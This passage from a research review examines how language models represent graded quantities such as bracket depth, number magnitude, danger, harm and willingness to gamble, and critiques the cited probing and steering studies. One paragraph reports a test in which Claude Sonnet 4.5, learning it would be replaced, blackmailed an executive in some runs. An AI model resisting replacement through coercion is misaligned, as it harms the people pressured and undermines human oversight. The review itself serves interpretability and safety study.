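| Table column | 9 | 0.983–0.996 | 1 | not given |
| Indentation | 6 | 0.943–0.947 | 2–3 | 4 and 4 |
| Table row | 15 | 0.746–0.821 | 1–4 | 2 and 1 |
| Bracket depth | 11 | 0.525–0.573 | 1 | 4 and 5 |
| Magnitude | 9 | 0.536–0.688 | 4–5 | 0 and 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column form clean one-dimensional manifolds, but the evidence doesn't support this for brackets. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while depth 0 lay far from them. One distant point is enough to make a single component explain most of the variance, even if the other ten points are in no order. The probe was also more than 99% accurate on its training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data. Although that is well above the 9% expected from guessing, the drop suggests that the probe learned shortcuts from particular tokens.

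Their explanation for the difference between tasks is also doubtful. They propose that bracket depth and table column are simple because a model can compute them from the current token alone. But the same opening bracket can be at depth 1 or depth 10, so a model has to count earlier brackets to find its depth, much as Haiku has to count earlier characters.

Bassi and Tomar looked for rotations like those in Haiku by measuring how much each attention head's transformation changed the distances between levels. They also calculated an ordinality score, the absolute Spearman correlation between the true order and the levels' positions on the leading component after the transformation. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that rearranged indentation most had ordinality scores of at least 0.77, while the heads that rearranged magnitude most scored no higher than 0.23. The Gemma models rearranged both quantities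 much less.

The indentation score is weaker evidence of order than it appears because there are only six levels. The order 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, 5 would score 0.77, and about one random order in ten would do at least as well. Several heads reached this score, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they all transformed the same few averages, so their scores are not independent. The low scores for magnitude are evidence against an ordered leading axis in those heads, although the nine-point circle shows that order can be preserved elsewhere.

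The lack of monotone features for magnitude also needs careful interpretation, because features that each rise and fall can together encode an order, as Haiku's count features do. In the Gemma models, however, the magnitude features went up and down erratically instead of covering successive ranges, which is stronger evidence that they lack an order.

Bassi and Tomar then replaced the part of an activation that lay along the three leading directions with the same part from an example at a different level. For table columns in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.11, while replacing three random directions had almost no effect. This confirms that the probe depends on the three leading directions, although the random baseline is weak because three random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions capture very little of an activation. Bassi and Tomar call the result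 causal confirmation in the abstract on the conference website, but they are more careful in the paper itself. They measured the effect on the probe and not on the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these directions.

### Linear readouts and logarithmic spacing

Studies of plain numbers disagree about whether models space them evenly or logarithmically, as in the Weber–Fechner law. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "linear", which can describe either the probe or the spacing. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B to predict the logarithms of numbers with 2 to 10 digits, not the numbers themselves. The study therefore supports the claim that a linear probe can read out the logarithm of a number, but provides no evidence that the models space numbers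 evenly.

The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them. A 1% error on a number near one million is about 10,000, so the probes are precise enough to rank numbers of very different sizes but not close ones. Zhu and colleagues also added the probe's direction to Mistral's activations during addition problems, and the model gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. This suggests that the direction affects the output, though it doesn't establish how numbers are spaced along it.

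AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing with a method that was not given the order of the numbers. They took groups of numbers near successive powers of ten, projected the models' activations for them onto the first principal component, and estimated a factor β by which the gap grows from one group to the next. Even spacing gives β = 10, because each gap is ten times the last, and logarithmic spacing gives β = 1. Across six models, β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, which is far closer to logarithmic spacing than to even spacing.

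The order itself was less consistent, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.93 in five models but only 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a supervised method to find a direction related to the numbers' values, the correlation for that model rose to 0.93. Its order could therefore be recovered, but not from the leading axis. The supervised method also gave larger values of β, up to about 15 in Mistral-7B. Its targets were evenly spaced numbers, so some of that spacing may have come from the method.

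Length is another possible explanation, since larger numbers have more digits. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the analysis with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the strings reached a correlation of 0.89, close to the 0.94 and 0.96 for numbers. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Large, the correlation was much lower for strings than for numbers, so length can't account for the result in every model.

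### The attempt to reconcile the two

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, March 2026) tested whether the distances between activations for different quantities follow differences in the quantities' values or in their logarithms. The study used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, as well as durations from one second to a year and physical distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli averaged the activations for each value over several sentences, then measured the distances between the averages.

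Logarithmic spacing fitted the measured distances better than even spacing in every case, across two models, three quantities and the later 16 layers of each model. For numbers in Llama-3-8B, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic spacing and 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. Cacioli concludes that both sides are right, because the overall spacing is logarithmic, but a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear probe can still recover values from it.

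The mathematical point is correct, but it isn't needed to explain the results of Zhu and colleagues, which already agree with Cacioli's. Cacioli says that Zhu and colleagues found a linear target worked better than a logarithmic one, but they used logarithms as the target throughout. Cacioli also acknowledges that other smooth scales that compress large numbers could produce similar correlations, so the exact formula remains uncertain.

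Llama's answers were most sensitive to the magnitude direction at an early layer, but the logarithmic pattern was strongest at a later one. Pushing activations along the magnitude direction at the early layer changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as pushing them in random directions, though the shift was only about 3 percentage points. At the later layer, the magnitude direction had little more effect than a random one. The model may use the later representation in a way that a push along one direction can't reveal.

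### Digits on circles

A model could also represent a number one digit at a time. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate probe for each digit position, with digit t placed on a circle at an angle of 36t degrees. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, these probes recovered every digit for 91% and 92% of new numbers. A probe that put all values up to 2,000 on one circle recovered the exact number less than 1% of the time.

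That last comparison is a strict test, because neighbouring values on such a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. A probe could miss the exact value almost every time and still rank most pairs correctly. Other number bases provide better evidence. Digits in base 9 or base 11 are spaced about as far apart on their circles as decimal digits, but probes for most other bases recovered no more than about 20% of numbers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports circular patterns for digits in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 2B, where linear probes performed poorly.

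Levy and Geva then moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it modulo 10. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should produce 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable intervention along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the circles influence the output, but the low success rate means the model may also use other representations, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

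A digit circle has no order of its own, since 9 is next to 0. To compare numbers, the model has to cut each circle between 9 and 0 and then compare the digits lexicographically, hundreds first, then tens, then units.

### What the codes predict for 99 and 100

Each way of representing numbers predicts different mistakes. On either scale, a smaller gap should make two numbers easier to confuse. For the digit code, suppose the model misreads one digit by one step around its circle. If 99 is written as 099, each pair has six digits that can each move either way, giving 12 possible misreadings. The table shows how many of them reverse the pair's order.

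| Pair | Gap with even spacing | Gap in base-10 logarithms | Misreadings that reverse the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.301 | 4 of 12 |
| 99 and 100 | 1 | 0.0044 | 3 of 12 |
| 100 and 101 | 1 | 0.0043 | 5 of 12 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 0.301 | 0 of 12 |

If numbers are evenly spaced, 99 and 100 are as easy to tell apart as 1 and 2, but on a logarithmic scale they are much harder, because the gap is about 69 times smaller. On either scale, 99 and 100 are about as easy to tell apart as 100 and 101. With the digit code, 99 and 100 are easier to tell apart because they differ in the hundreds digit, while 100 and 101 differ only in the last digit. Comparing error rates on these pairs could therefore distinguish all three codes.

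None of the studies above ran this exact test, but Levy and Geva ran a related one. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in only one digit. Its error rate was 6% when the units digit differed, 3% for the tens digit and 8% for the hundreds digit. The average gap is a hundred times larger for hundreds than for units, so a model that relied on either scale should have made far fewer mistakes on the hundreds.

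The misreading model doesn't fit these results well either, because it also predicts the fewest reversals when the hundreds differ. Some errors may have nothing to do with how a language model represents numbers. In Cacioli's tests, for example, Mistral compared digits at chance level because it chose answers by their position. Errors in addition are clearer evidence that language models represent numbers digit by digit. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If it represented numbers as points on a line, its wrong answers would more often be close to the correct value.

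The codes may well coexist, with a rough logarithmic magnitude for estimates and separate digits for exact answers. When Cacioli asked Llama to compare quantities in different notations, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", its accuracy was 75% when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5% and 89% when it was three times as large, as a logarithmic scale would predict. If both codes are present, they can conflict. For example, a misread hundreds digit could change 100 to 200 in the model's answer while a magnitude probe still placed the number next to 99.

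### Concepts that form a partial order

Concepts form a partial order, which a single line or curve can't fully represent. Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, but neither dogs nor cats include the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) represents this order with many directions, one for each attribute, such as "has fur" or "can fly". A concept has an attribute if its score on the attribute's direction exceeds a threshold, and it falls under another concept if it has all of that concept's attributes.

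Xiong proves that these thresholds always produce a consistent hierarchy. Like the consistency of sorting by a single score, this is guaranteed for any table of objects and attributes, so it is not evidence about the network. The evidence comes from comparing the inferred inclusions with WordNet, a dictionary that lists which concepts fall under which. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method's F1 score, which balances missed inclusions against false ones, was 77% for animals and 68% for events, compared with about 50% for random directions.

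These results suggest that the activations contain much of the hierarchy, but GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels that Xiong used to find the directions, so some of the structure may come from the labels. The test also used graded inclusion instead of strict thresholds, so A can count as falling under B, and B under C, without A counting as falling under C. A good F1 score therefore doesn't guarantee a transitive order.

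## Danger, harm and risk inside the model: graded inputs and steering

Danger is harder to grade than a number or a date, partly because the word "risk" refers to three different quantities:

- Danger is how likely and how severe the harm in a situation is.
- Spread is how far a gamble's possible outcomes lie from their average.
- Willingness to gamble is how much spread a chooser accepts for a given average payoff.

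A direction that researchers label "risk" could track danger, the spread of possible outcomes, or willingness to gamble. A drug dose that is certain to kill is extremely dangerous but has no spread, because only one outcome is possible. A coin toss that pays $0 or $100 has a wide spread around its average of $50 but isn't dangerous. Someone who prefers the toss to a sure $50 is more willing to gamble than someone who takes the money.

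### A painkiller dose as a graded input

One can test monotonicity for danger by changing only a single number in a prompt. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes such a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotion words. They ran the stories back through the model and extracted a direction for each emotion from the activations. They then gave the model a message from a user who had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and wanted advice, and scored the activations along these directions just before the model's reply. As the stated dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell.

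The "afraid" direction came from stories and wasn't fitted to doses, so the fitting can't have supplied the order, as it can when a probe is fitted to dates. The prompts differ only in the number, so the model can't be reacting to an alarming word. This makes the result good evidence that the activations carry some information about how dangerous the dose is.

However, a larger dose is also a larger number, so the score might partly reflect the size of the number rather than the danger. Mixing units would test this, since 8 grams is a larger dose than 1,000 milligrams but a smaller number. Another test would be to use a quantity for which more is safer, such as the hours left before a storm arrives. The fall in "calm" may not be independent evidence, because if the two directions are partly opposed, a single shift in the activation can raise one score and lower the other.

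Anthropic also found that these directions mostly encode the emotion relevant to what the model is currently writing or about to write. The score before the reply may therefore reflect how much alarm the reply will express rather than the danger itself, though the two usually correlate.

### Why rising curves don't compare kinds of danger

Suppose the "afraid" score also rises with the size of a chemical spill. The two curves rank the doses and rank the spills, but they give no evidence about whether a particular dose is worse than a particular spill. If we add 100 to every spill's score, both curves still rise, but every spill may outrank every dose. With five doses and five spills, there are 252 ways to rank all ten without ties that keep both sequences in order, and both curves rise in every one.

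The amount of fear in a text can also differ from the danger it describes. A story about a spider may contain more fear than a leaflet about high blood pressure, although high blood pressure kills far more people. A direction extracted from stories could reflect this mismatch, so its scores might rank topics in the wrong order of danger even if they are perfectly monotone within each topic.

Graded tests don't have to use numbers. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) is a set of short scenes that convey emotions without naming them, some at peak intensity and others at moderate intensity. A peak scene of rage, for example, involves a betrayal with immediate and irreversible consequences, while the moderate version is more ambiguous, more distant in time or less serious. A clinical psychologist set the levels by judgement. If a direction measures intensity, the peak scenes should score higher, but if it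 responds only to the category of emotion, both versions should score about the same. The paper provides the scenes but doesn't run this comparison. With only two levels, the test could show whether the score rises with intensity, but not the shape of the curve.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that different words for fear mark different degrees of it. For each of 16 fear-related directions, the study found the 20 passages of ordinary text with the highest scores. The 320 results included only 72 distinct peaks. The directions for the near-synonyms *frightened* and *scared* predictably shared 19 of their 20 passages, but the overlap across the whole group suggests that the directions act as one fear detector at high scores. The score on a single direction could still rise with the degree of fear.

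High scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In the same study, about half of the emotion directions' peaks fell on tokens that structure the text rather than carry content, versus two thirds for random directions.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Most research on how language models represent harm internally concerns requests to a chatbot, where the danger is what could happen if the model complied. A direction for harm is easy to confuse with a direction for refusal, because models usually refuse the requests that researchers label harmful.

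Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal in three chat models by reading activations at different tokens. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They computed a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, by subtracting the average for accepted instructions from the average for refused ones. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

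That figure alone is weak evidence, because activations at two different tokens could differ for many reasons. The intervention is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to switch the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. The refusal direction therefore seems to encode the form of the response more than a judgement about harm, so a ranking by refusal scores shouldn't be read as a ranking of harms.

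### Whether harm lies on one axis

Zhao and colleagues also computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category of harm. In Qwen2-7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89.

The researchers then tested how often subtracting each direction reversed the model's judgement of requests in the hate category. Subtracting either the hate direction or the adult content direction made the model answer "No" to the question about harm in every case. Subtracting the political campaigning direction did so in only 32% of cases, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so in 52%. If harm lay on one axis, it should have made little difference which category the direction came from.

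*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The study trained probes for different kinds of harm and measured how many dimensions the probes' weights occupied. At all but one layer of the main model, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the total.

A short calculation shows how far apart these results are. Suppose ten directions have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c. The share of their total squared length that the best single line captures is

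(1 + 9c)/10

A cosine of c = 0.6 gives a share of 64%, and a share of 95% would require a cosine of about 0.94. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Trained probes can find different directions from those obtained by subtracting averages, and a few probes with large weights can dominate a total of squared lengths. In Qwen2-7B, which both studies used, the probes were also further from lying along a single line than in the main model.

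The subconcept study then removed the first probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. These again lay close to a single line, at right angles to the first. Information about harm may therefore extend beyond one axis even in that study. Both results are probably best explained by a large shared component plus parts that depend on the category, though the studies differ on how large those parts are.

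Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 can give opposite answers about which of two harms is worse. In an invented two-dimensional example, the direction for one category is (1, 0) and the direction for another is (0.6, 0.8). A harm at (3, 0) scores 3 on the first direction and 1.8 on the second, while a harm at (2, 2) scores 2 on the first and 2.8 on the second.

How a model represents harm may depend on who is harmed as well as on the category of harm. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pain direction from 25 open models by subtracting the average activation for five kinds of control sentence, including sentences about fear and other negative emotions, from the average for five kinds of pain. In conversations, the pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering that the user described. The directions for fear and negative emotion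 showed the opposite pattern. The ranking of two similarly severe harms could therefore depend on who suffers them and which direction the researcher chooses.

### Why a harm score need not measure degree

Most harm probes learn from two classes, harmful and harmless. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, trained probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B with binary labels and reached F1 scores between 83% and 99% on three benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that real uses may need finer risk scores.

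A two-class probe learns how strongly a text indicates one class over the other, which can be unrelated to severity. Suppose the phrase "pick a lock" appears in 10% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of harmless ones, while "the town reservoir" appears in 0.2% and 0.1%. The first phrase is 100 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, and the second is only twice as common. A probe that relied on these phrases would score them by the natural logarithms of these ratios, about 4.6 and 0.7, so it would rank a request to pick a lock far above a request to poison the town reservoir. This ranking would be correct for classification, because "pick a lock" is the clearer sign of a harmful prompt.

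Real scores similarly depend on the training examples. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harmfulness score and tested it on a standard content moderation dataset. With Qwen2, it recognised only 39.5% of the hateful passages, and it scored an antisemitic text about capitalism among the least harmful. After they added a small number of examples from the relevant category, it recognised 91.9%. A low score may therefore mean only that a text is unlike the harmful examples used to build the direction.

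A direction trained on two classes can still give some inputs an intermediate score. Tagliabue and colleagues tested their direction on sentences about painless injuries, which they had not used to build it. In every model, these sentences scored below the painful ones and above all the other controls. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that, at the last token, the model has only just processed the information that there is no pain and may not have fully integrated it. When they averaged over all tokens, the injury sentences scored closer to the other controls. An intermediate score can therefore result from conflicting cues as well as from an intermediate degree of the quantity.

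Other consistency tests need only two classes. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, checked whether a probe's judgement reverses when a harmful statement is negated. They fitted the probe without harm labels to 16 language models and calculated a contradiction index, the estimated probability that a model accepts both statements in an opposing pair or rejects both. If the probe gives the safe statement a 0.92 chance of being true and the harmful one 0.14, the index is

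0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.20

Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker worsened the consistency scores in the models that had represented the pairs well. This suggests that in those models the probe depends on the meaning of the negation, not just on the presence of an extra word. The test covers only one kind of stability, so a probe could pass it and still rank a theft above a murder.

A direct test of severity needs items at more than two levels. For example, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) estimates a harm axis from choices among outcomes ranging from a ten-minute wait to a hundred deaths.

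### Harm scores across languages

A stable harm score should also stay the same when a request is translated. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested a harmfulness direction in 23 languages and three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). They computed the direction from ten languages that are common on the web, including English and Chinese, and applied it to the others.

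The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts far better than chance in every language, with an AUC above 0.85 in most of them. But in the six rarest languages, which include Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba, harmful prompts scored lower on average. The models also refused 43.9% of harmful prompts in these languages, compared with 87.9% in the common ones, so they often failed to refuse prompts even when their activations encoded the harm.

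Harmful prompts therefore mostly score higher than harmless ones within a language, but scores aren't comparable between languages. If the same request scores lower in Yoruba than in English, a ranking of requests from both languages will put some of them in the wrong order. The date probes had a similar problem when comparing books with films.

For classification, the shift is fairly easy to correct. Aziz and colleagues kept the direction fixed and chose a new cut-off for each rare language. One or two harmful and harmless examples were often enough to improve the results. But this doesn't show that translation preserves the spacing or order of different harms, because the prompts again had only two labels.

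### Willingness to gamble in Gemma-2-9B

Gambles are easier to grade than harms because an experimenter can set every probability. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) measured willingness to gamble in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. All their gambles paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied.

The model made 3,000 choices between two gambles. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other. The order of the two options was random, and the prompt didn't mention earlier choices. The method assumes that every gamble z has a positive value π(z) and that the model chooses a new gamble z′ over the current one with probability

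π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

Under this rule, a gamble with twice the value of the other wins two times out of three. Over a long series, the gambles that stay appear in proportion to their values, so their frequencies show what the model prefers. This is a Bradley–Terry model with log π as the score, so the frequencies would not show any cycle in the choices.

Zhu and colleagues then presented each gamble separately, asked the model to describe its appeal in one word, and saved the activations. They used Lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero, to predict a gamble's value on the map from these activations, and used the weights as a steering direction. For comparison, they built a second direction from the highest price the model said it would pay for each gamble and a third from the difference between words such as *danger* and words such as *safety*.

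They tested the directions on four choices between a sure and a risky option, such as $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. Adding the direction based on the model's own choices, or the one based on its own prices, made the model pick the risky option more often, and subtracting either made it do so less often. The direction based on words had little effect. Steering worked best in layers close to the output.

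The same method also affected judgements of danger. The model rated 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, from 1 for no risk to 7 for extreme risk. The direction from the 3,000 choices changed these ratings the most, and it worked best in an early layer. When the model completed sentences about the activities, adding the direction led to milder phrases such as "a minor offense", while subtracting it led to stronger disapproval. One explanation is that the model gambles more when its estimate of danger is lower. But the directions for the two tasks came from separate regressions at different layers, so the results don't establish that one internal quantity controls both.

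### What the steering direction measures

The regression predicted how much the model preferred each gamble, and preference depends on the average payoff as well as the spread. Almost anyone would like a gamble with a 90% chance of $100, so the direction could encode attractiveness in general. Using only gambles with the same average could isolate willingness to gamble. For example, if $0 and $100 each have probability q and $50 has the remaining probability, the average is always $50 and the variance is 5,000q. Preferences among these gambles depend only on how the chooser responds to spread.

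The position of the options could also matter. In Zhu and colleagues' example prompt, the risky gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B. If all four test questions used this order, a direction that favoured the letter A would produce the same results, and such an effect would be expected near the output. Swapping the letters would test for this bias. It could not explain the changes in the danger ratings, which don't involve these letters.

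The two directions based on behaviour were meant to capture the same preferences over the same gambles, so they should have agreed. But their correlation was −0.63 in layer 1, 0.04 in layer 10 and 0.64 in the last layer compared. The measured direction therefore depends on how researchers ask about preferences, at least in the early layers.

Questionnaires have similar problems. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six models a 13-question test of willingness to take financial risks. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option gets the highest risk score, but it also has the highest average payoff, $5,000, so someone who cares only about the average payoff would choose it too. All six models scored in the "average" range. A model's measured willingness to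 gamble also depends strongly on the role it is asked to play. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 22.7 to 44.6 when the prompt encouraged boldness and fell to 15.9 when it encouraged caution.

### Stochastic dominance as a consistency test

No choice between a sure $50 and a coin toss for $0 or $100 is inconsistent, because either can suit a reasonable person. But if we take a gamble and move some probability from $0 to $100, the new gamble should never be worse. This holds for every chooser who prefers more money, however cautious. If u is the value the chooser places on an amount, moving a probability t changes the expected value of the gamble by

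t × (u(100) − u(0))

which is positive whenever $100 is better than nothing.

The general rule is called first-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower, and is higher for some amount. With payoffs of $0, $50 and $100, one gamble dominates another if its chance of $0 is no higher, its chance of $100 is no lower, and at least one of these chances differs. Dominance is a partial order, since neither the sure $50 nor the coin toss dominates the other.

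The test can expose a model that treats spread as danger. Suppose it scores a gamble as the average payoff minus 0.03 times the variance. A certain $0 scores 0. A 10% chance of $100 has an average of 10 and a variance of 900, so it scores 10 − 27 = −17. The model would rank the gamble below $0 even though the gamble can't lose money, an error that a test for cycles would miss.

To apply the test to activations, a researcher could vary the probabilities of $0, $50 and $100 in steps of 10%, which gives 66 gambles. In 55 of them, $0 has a probability of at least 10%, so the researcher can move 10% from $0 to $100 and check that the score doesn't fall. Checking the smaller moves, from $0 to $50 and from $50 to $100, takes 110 comparisons. These cover every case of dominance on the grid, because a series of such moves connects any gamble to each gamble that dominates it.

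Zhu and colleagues don't report this test, but their data should allow a version of it. If both gambles were drawn at random from all possible combinations of the three probabilities, one would dominate the other in two thirds of pairs. Their pairs differ somewhat because one gamble is always the previous winner, but many of the 3,000 choices probably still included a dominated gamble. Another check is whether the map of preferences gives a certain $100 the highest value, as it should. Because the model's choices are partly random, choosing a dominated gamble would be a serious violation only if it happened in more than half of repeated trials.

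A model that always maximizes expected utility, with utility that always rises with money, will never violate dominance. Wang and colleagues tested how well various utility functions predicted the six models' choices between lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% for a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, where guessing would give about 50%. A poor fit doesn't prove that a model violates dominance, and even a model with a good fit could violate it in the choices the function mispredicts. Checking for violations therefore requires pairs in which one lottery dominates the other.

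### Whether stronger steering has a stronger effect

If the steering direction v has length 1, adding c times v to an activation raises its score on v by exactly c, so the score at that layer always rises with steering strength. The model's behaviour doesn't have to change in the same way, because later layers transform the activation nonlinearly.

One reason is that transformers rescale activations between steps. Suppose an activation has length 100 and is at right angles to v. With c = 100, the original activation and the added steering vector contribute equally to the result. With c = 900, the part that comes from the original activation is only about 11% as long as the whole vector after rescaling. So very strong steering can erase the information about the task instead of making the model more fearful or more willing to gamble.

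Some results are nevertheless orderly. As Tagliabue and colleagues added more of the pain direction on neutral prompts, the models' text moved from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure. But steering also reversed one ordering that matters for safety. Told to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, a steered 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose the harmful one 94% of the time, so steering with a pain direction does not always make a model more averse to harm.

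Anthropic's study includes a known exception. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant at a fictional company, discovers that it is about to be replaced, and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of "anger" also raised it, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

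This is non-monotonic if the outcome is the rate of blackmail, but exposing the affair to everyone might count as a further increase if responses are ranked by aggressiveness. Whether steering is monotonic therefore depends partly on how the experimenter orders the possible behaviours.

In other cases, stronger steering has no further effect. Gemma-2-2B, the smaller model Zhu and colleagues tested, always chose the risky gamble, and none of their steering directions noticeably changed this. Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the harmfulness direction to Qwen2.5-7B and found that refusals of harmful prompts peaked at a lower strength in common languages than in rare ones. Past that peak, a higher harm score no longer produced more refusals in the common languages.

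Small models may also break down before they show a graded response. In *does gpt 2 have a fear direction*, an informal experiment on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Magee (2026) found a direction that completely separated frightening from calm situations in held-out prompts. When Magee added this direction while the model answered a question about a roommate's private messages, only a strength of 5 gave an interpretable answer. At 10 the model kept repeating that it was confused, and at 15 that it was angry. Subtracting the direction made the text incoherent. The change from confusion to anger resembles a non-monotonic emotional response, but Magee notes that GPT-2 often repeats itself when anything disturbs its activations. Adding random directions of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

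## Choice tests: whether judgements of harm and value are transitive

A model's choices between pairs of harms can form a cycle, unlike scores along a direction for harm. Choices are also harder to interpret, because a language model that must answer "1" or "2" gives each answer a probability. If it gives a probability of 51% to the answer that a theft is worse than a lie, it isn't clear whether it ranks the theft as worse or treats the two as equal. A test of transitivity therefore needs a rule for turning probabilities into an order.

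### Three rules for probabilistic choices

Wasson and colleagues asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse, and used three rules from decision theory. Researchers developed these rules for people, who also don't always answer the same question the same way.

- The majority rule (formally, the weak utility model) requires one ranking of all the items. In every pair, the model must favour the higher-ranked item with a probability of at least one half.
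- The nine-tenths rule (the high certainty model) also requires one ranking, but the model must favour the higher-ranked item with a probability of at least 0.9.
- The mixture rule (the general random utility model) allows several rankings. The model draws one of them at random for each judgement and follows it without error.

A model can pass the mixture rule and still have cyclic majorities. Suppose each of its judgements follows one of three transitive rankings, ABC, BCA or CAB, drawn with equal probability. It then places A above B, B above C, and C above A, each two times out of three.

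The reverse can also happen. Suppose a model always places A above B and B above C, but places A above C only half the time. These choices satisfy the majority rule with the ranking ABC. No mixture can produce them, because every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. If P(A, B) is the probability of placing A above B, every mixture must satisfy

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

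In this example the left side is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Checking this inequality for all triples is enough for up to five items. Seven items require further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues used a program to search for suitable weights on all 5,040 possible rankings.

### Seven moral principles in twelve sets

Each violation in the study broke one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. These principles come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. A one-sentence vignette described each violation, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike. People had already rated the vignettes for wrongness, and the researchers used these ratings to form six blocks of decreasing severity, each with one vignette per principle.

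Seven vignettes make 21 pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model's first output token, so the cycles can't come from random sampling of answers. The table shows how many of the 12 sets satisfied each rule. The last column totals the cyclic triples listed in the paper, out of 420 per model (35 per set).

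| Model | Majority | Nine tenths | Mixture | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

Transitive choices in 36 of 60 sets is far above chance, although Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' moral choices have only partial and unstable structure. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs in a set, there would be 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible outcomes, and only 7! = 5,040 of them, or about 0.24%, would be transitive. Sixty sets decided this way would include 0.14 transitive sets on average.

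The 24 sets that failed the majority rule were also close to passing it. In 15 of them, only one triple was cyclic, and reversing a single choice would have removed the cycle. Across all the sets, 1.9% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss.

The low count for the mixture rule is harder to interpret, because very small inconsistencies can violate this rule. If a model ranks A above B and B above C with certainty but A above C with a probability of 0.95, it satisfies the nine-tenths rule and violates the mixture rule. At least three of the eight sets that satisfied the nine-tenths rule failed the mixture rule, so a failure doesn't show that a model's choices are disorderly.

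### When the order of presentation decides

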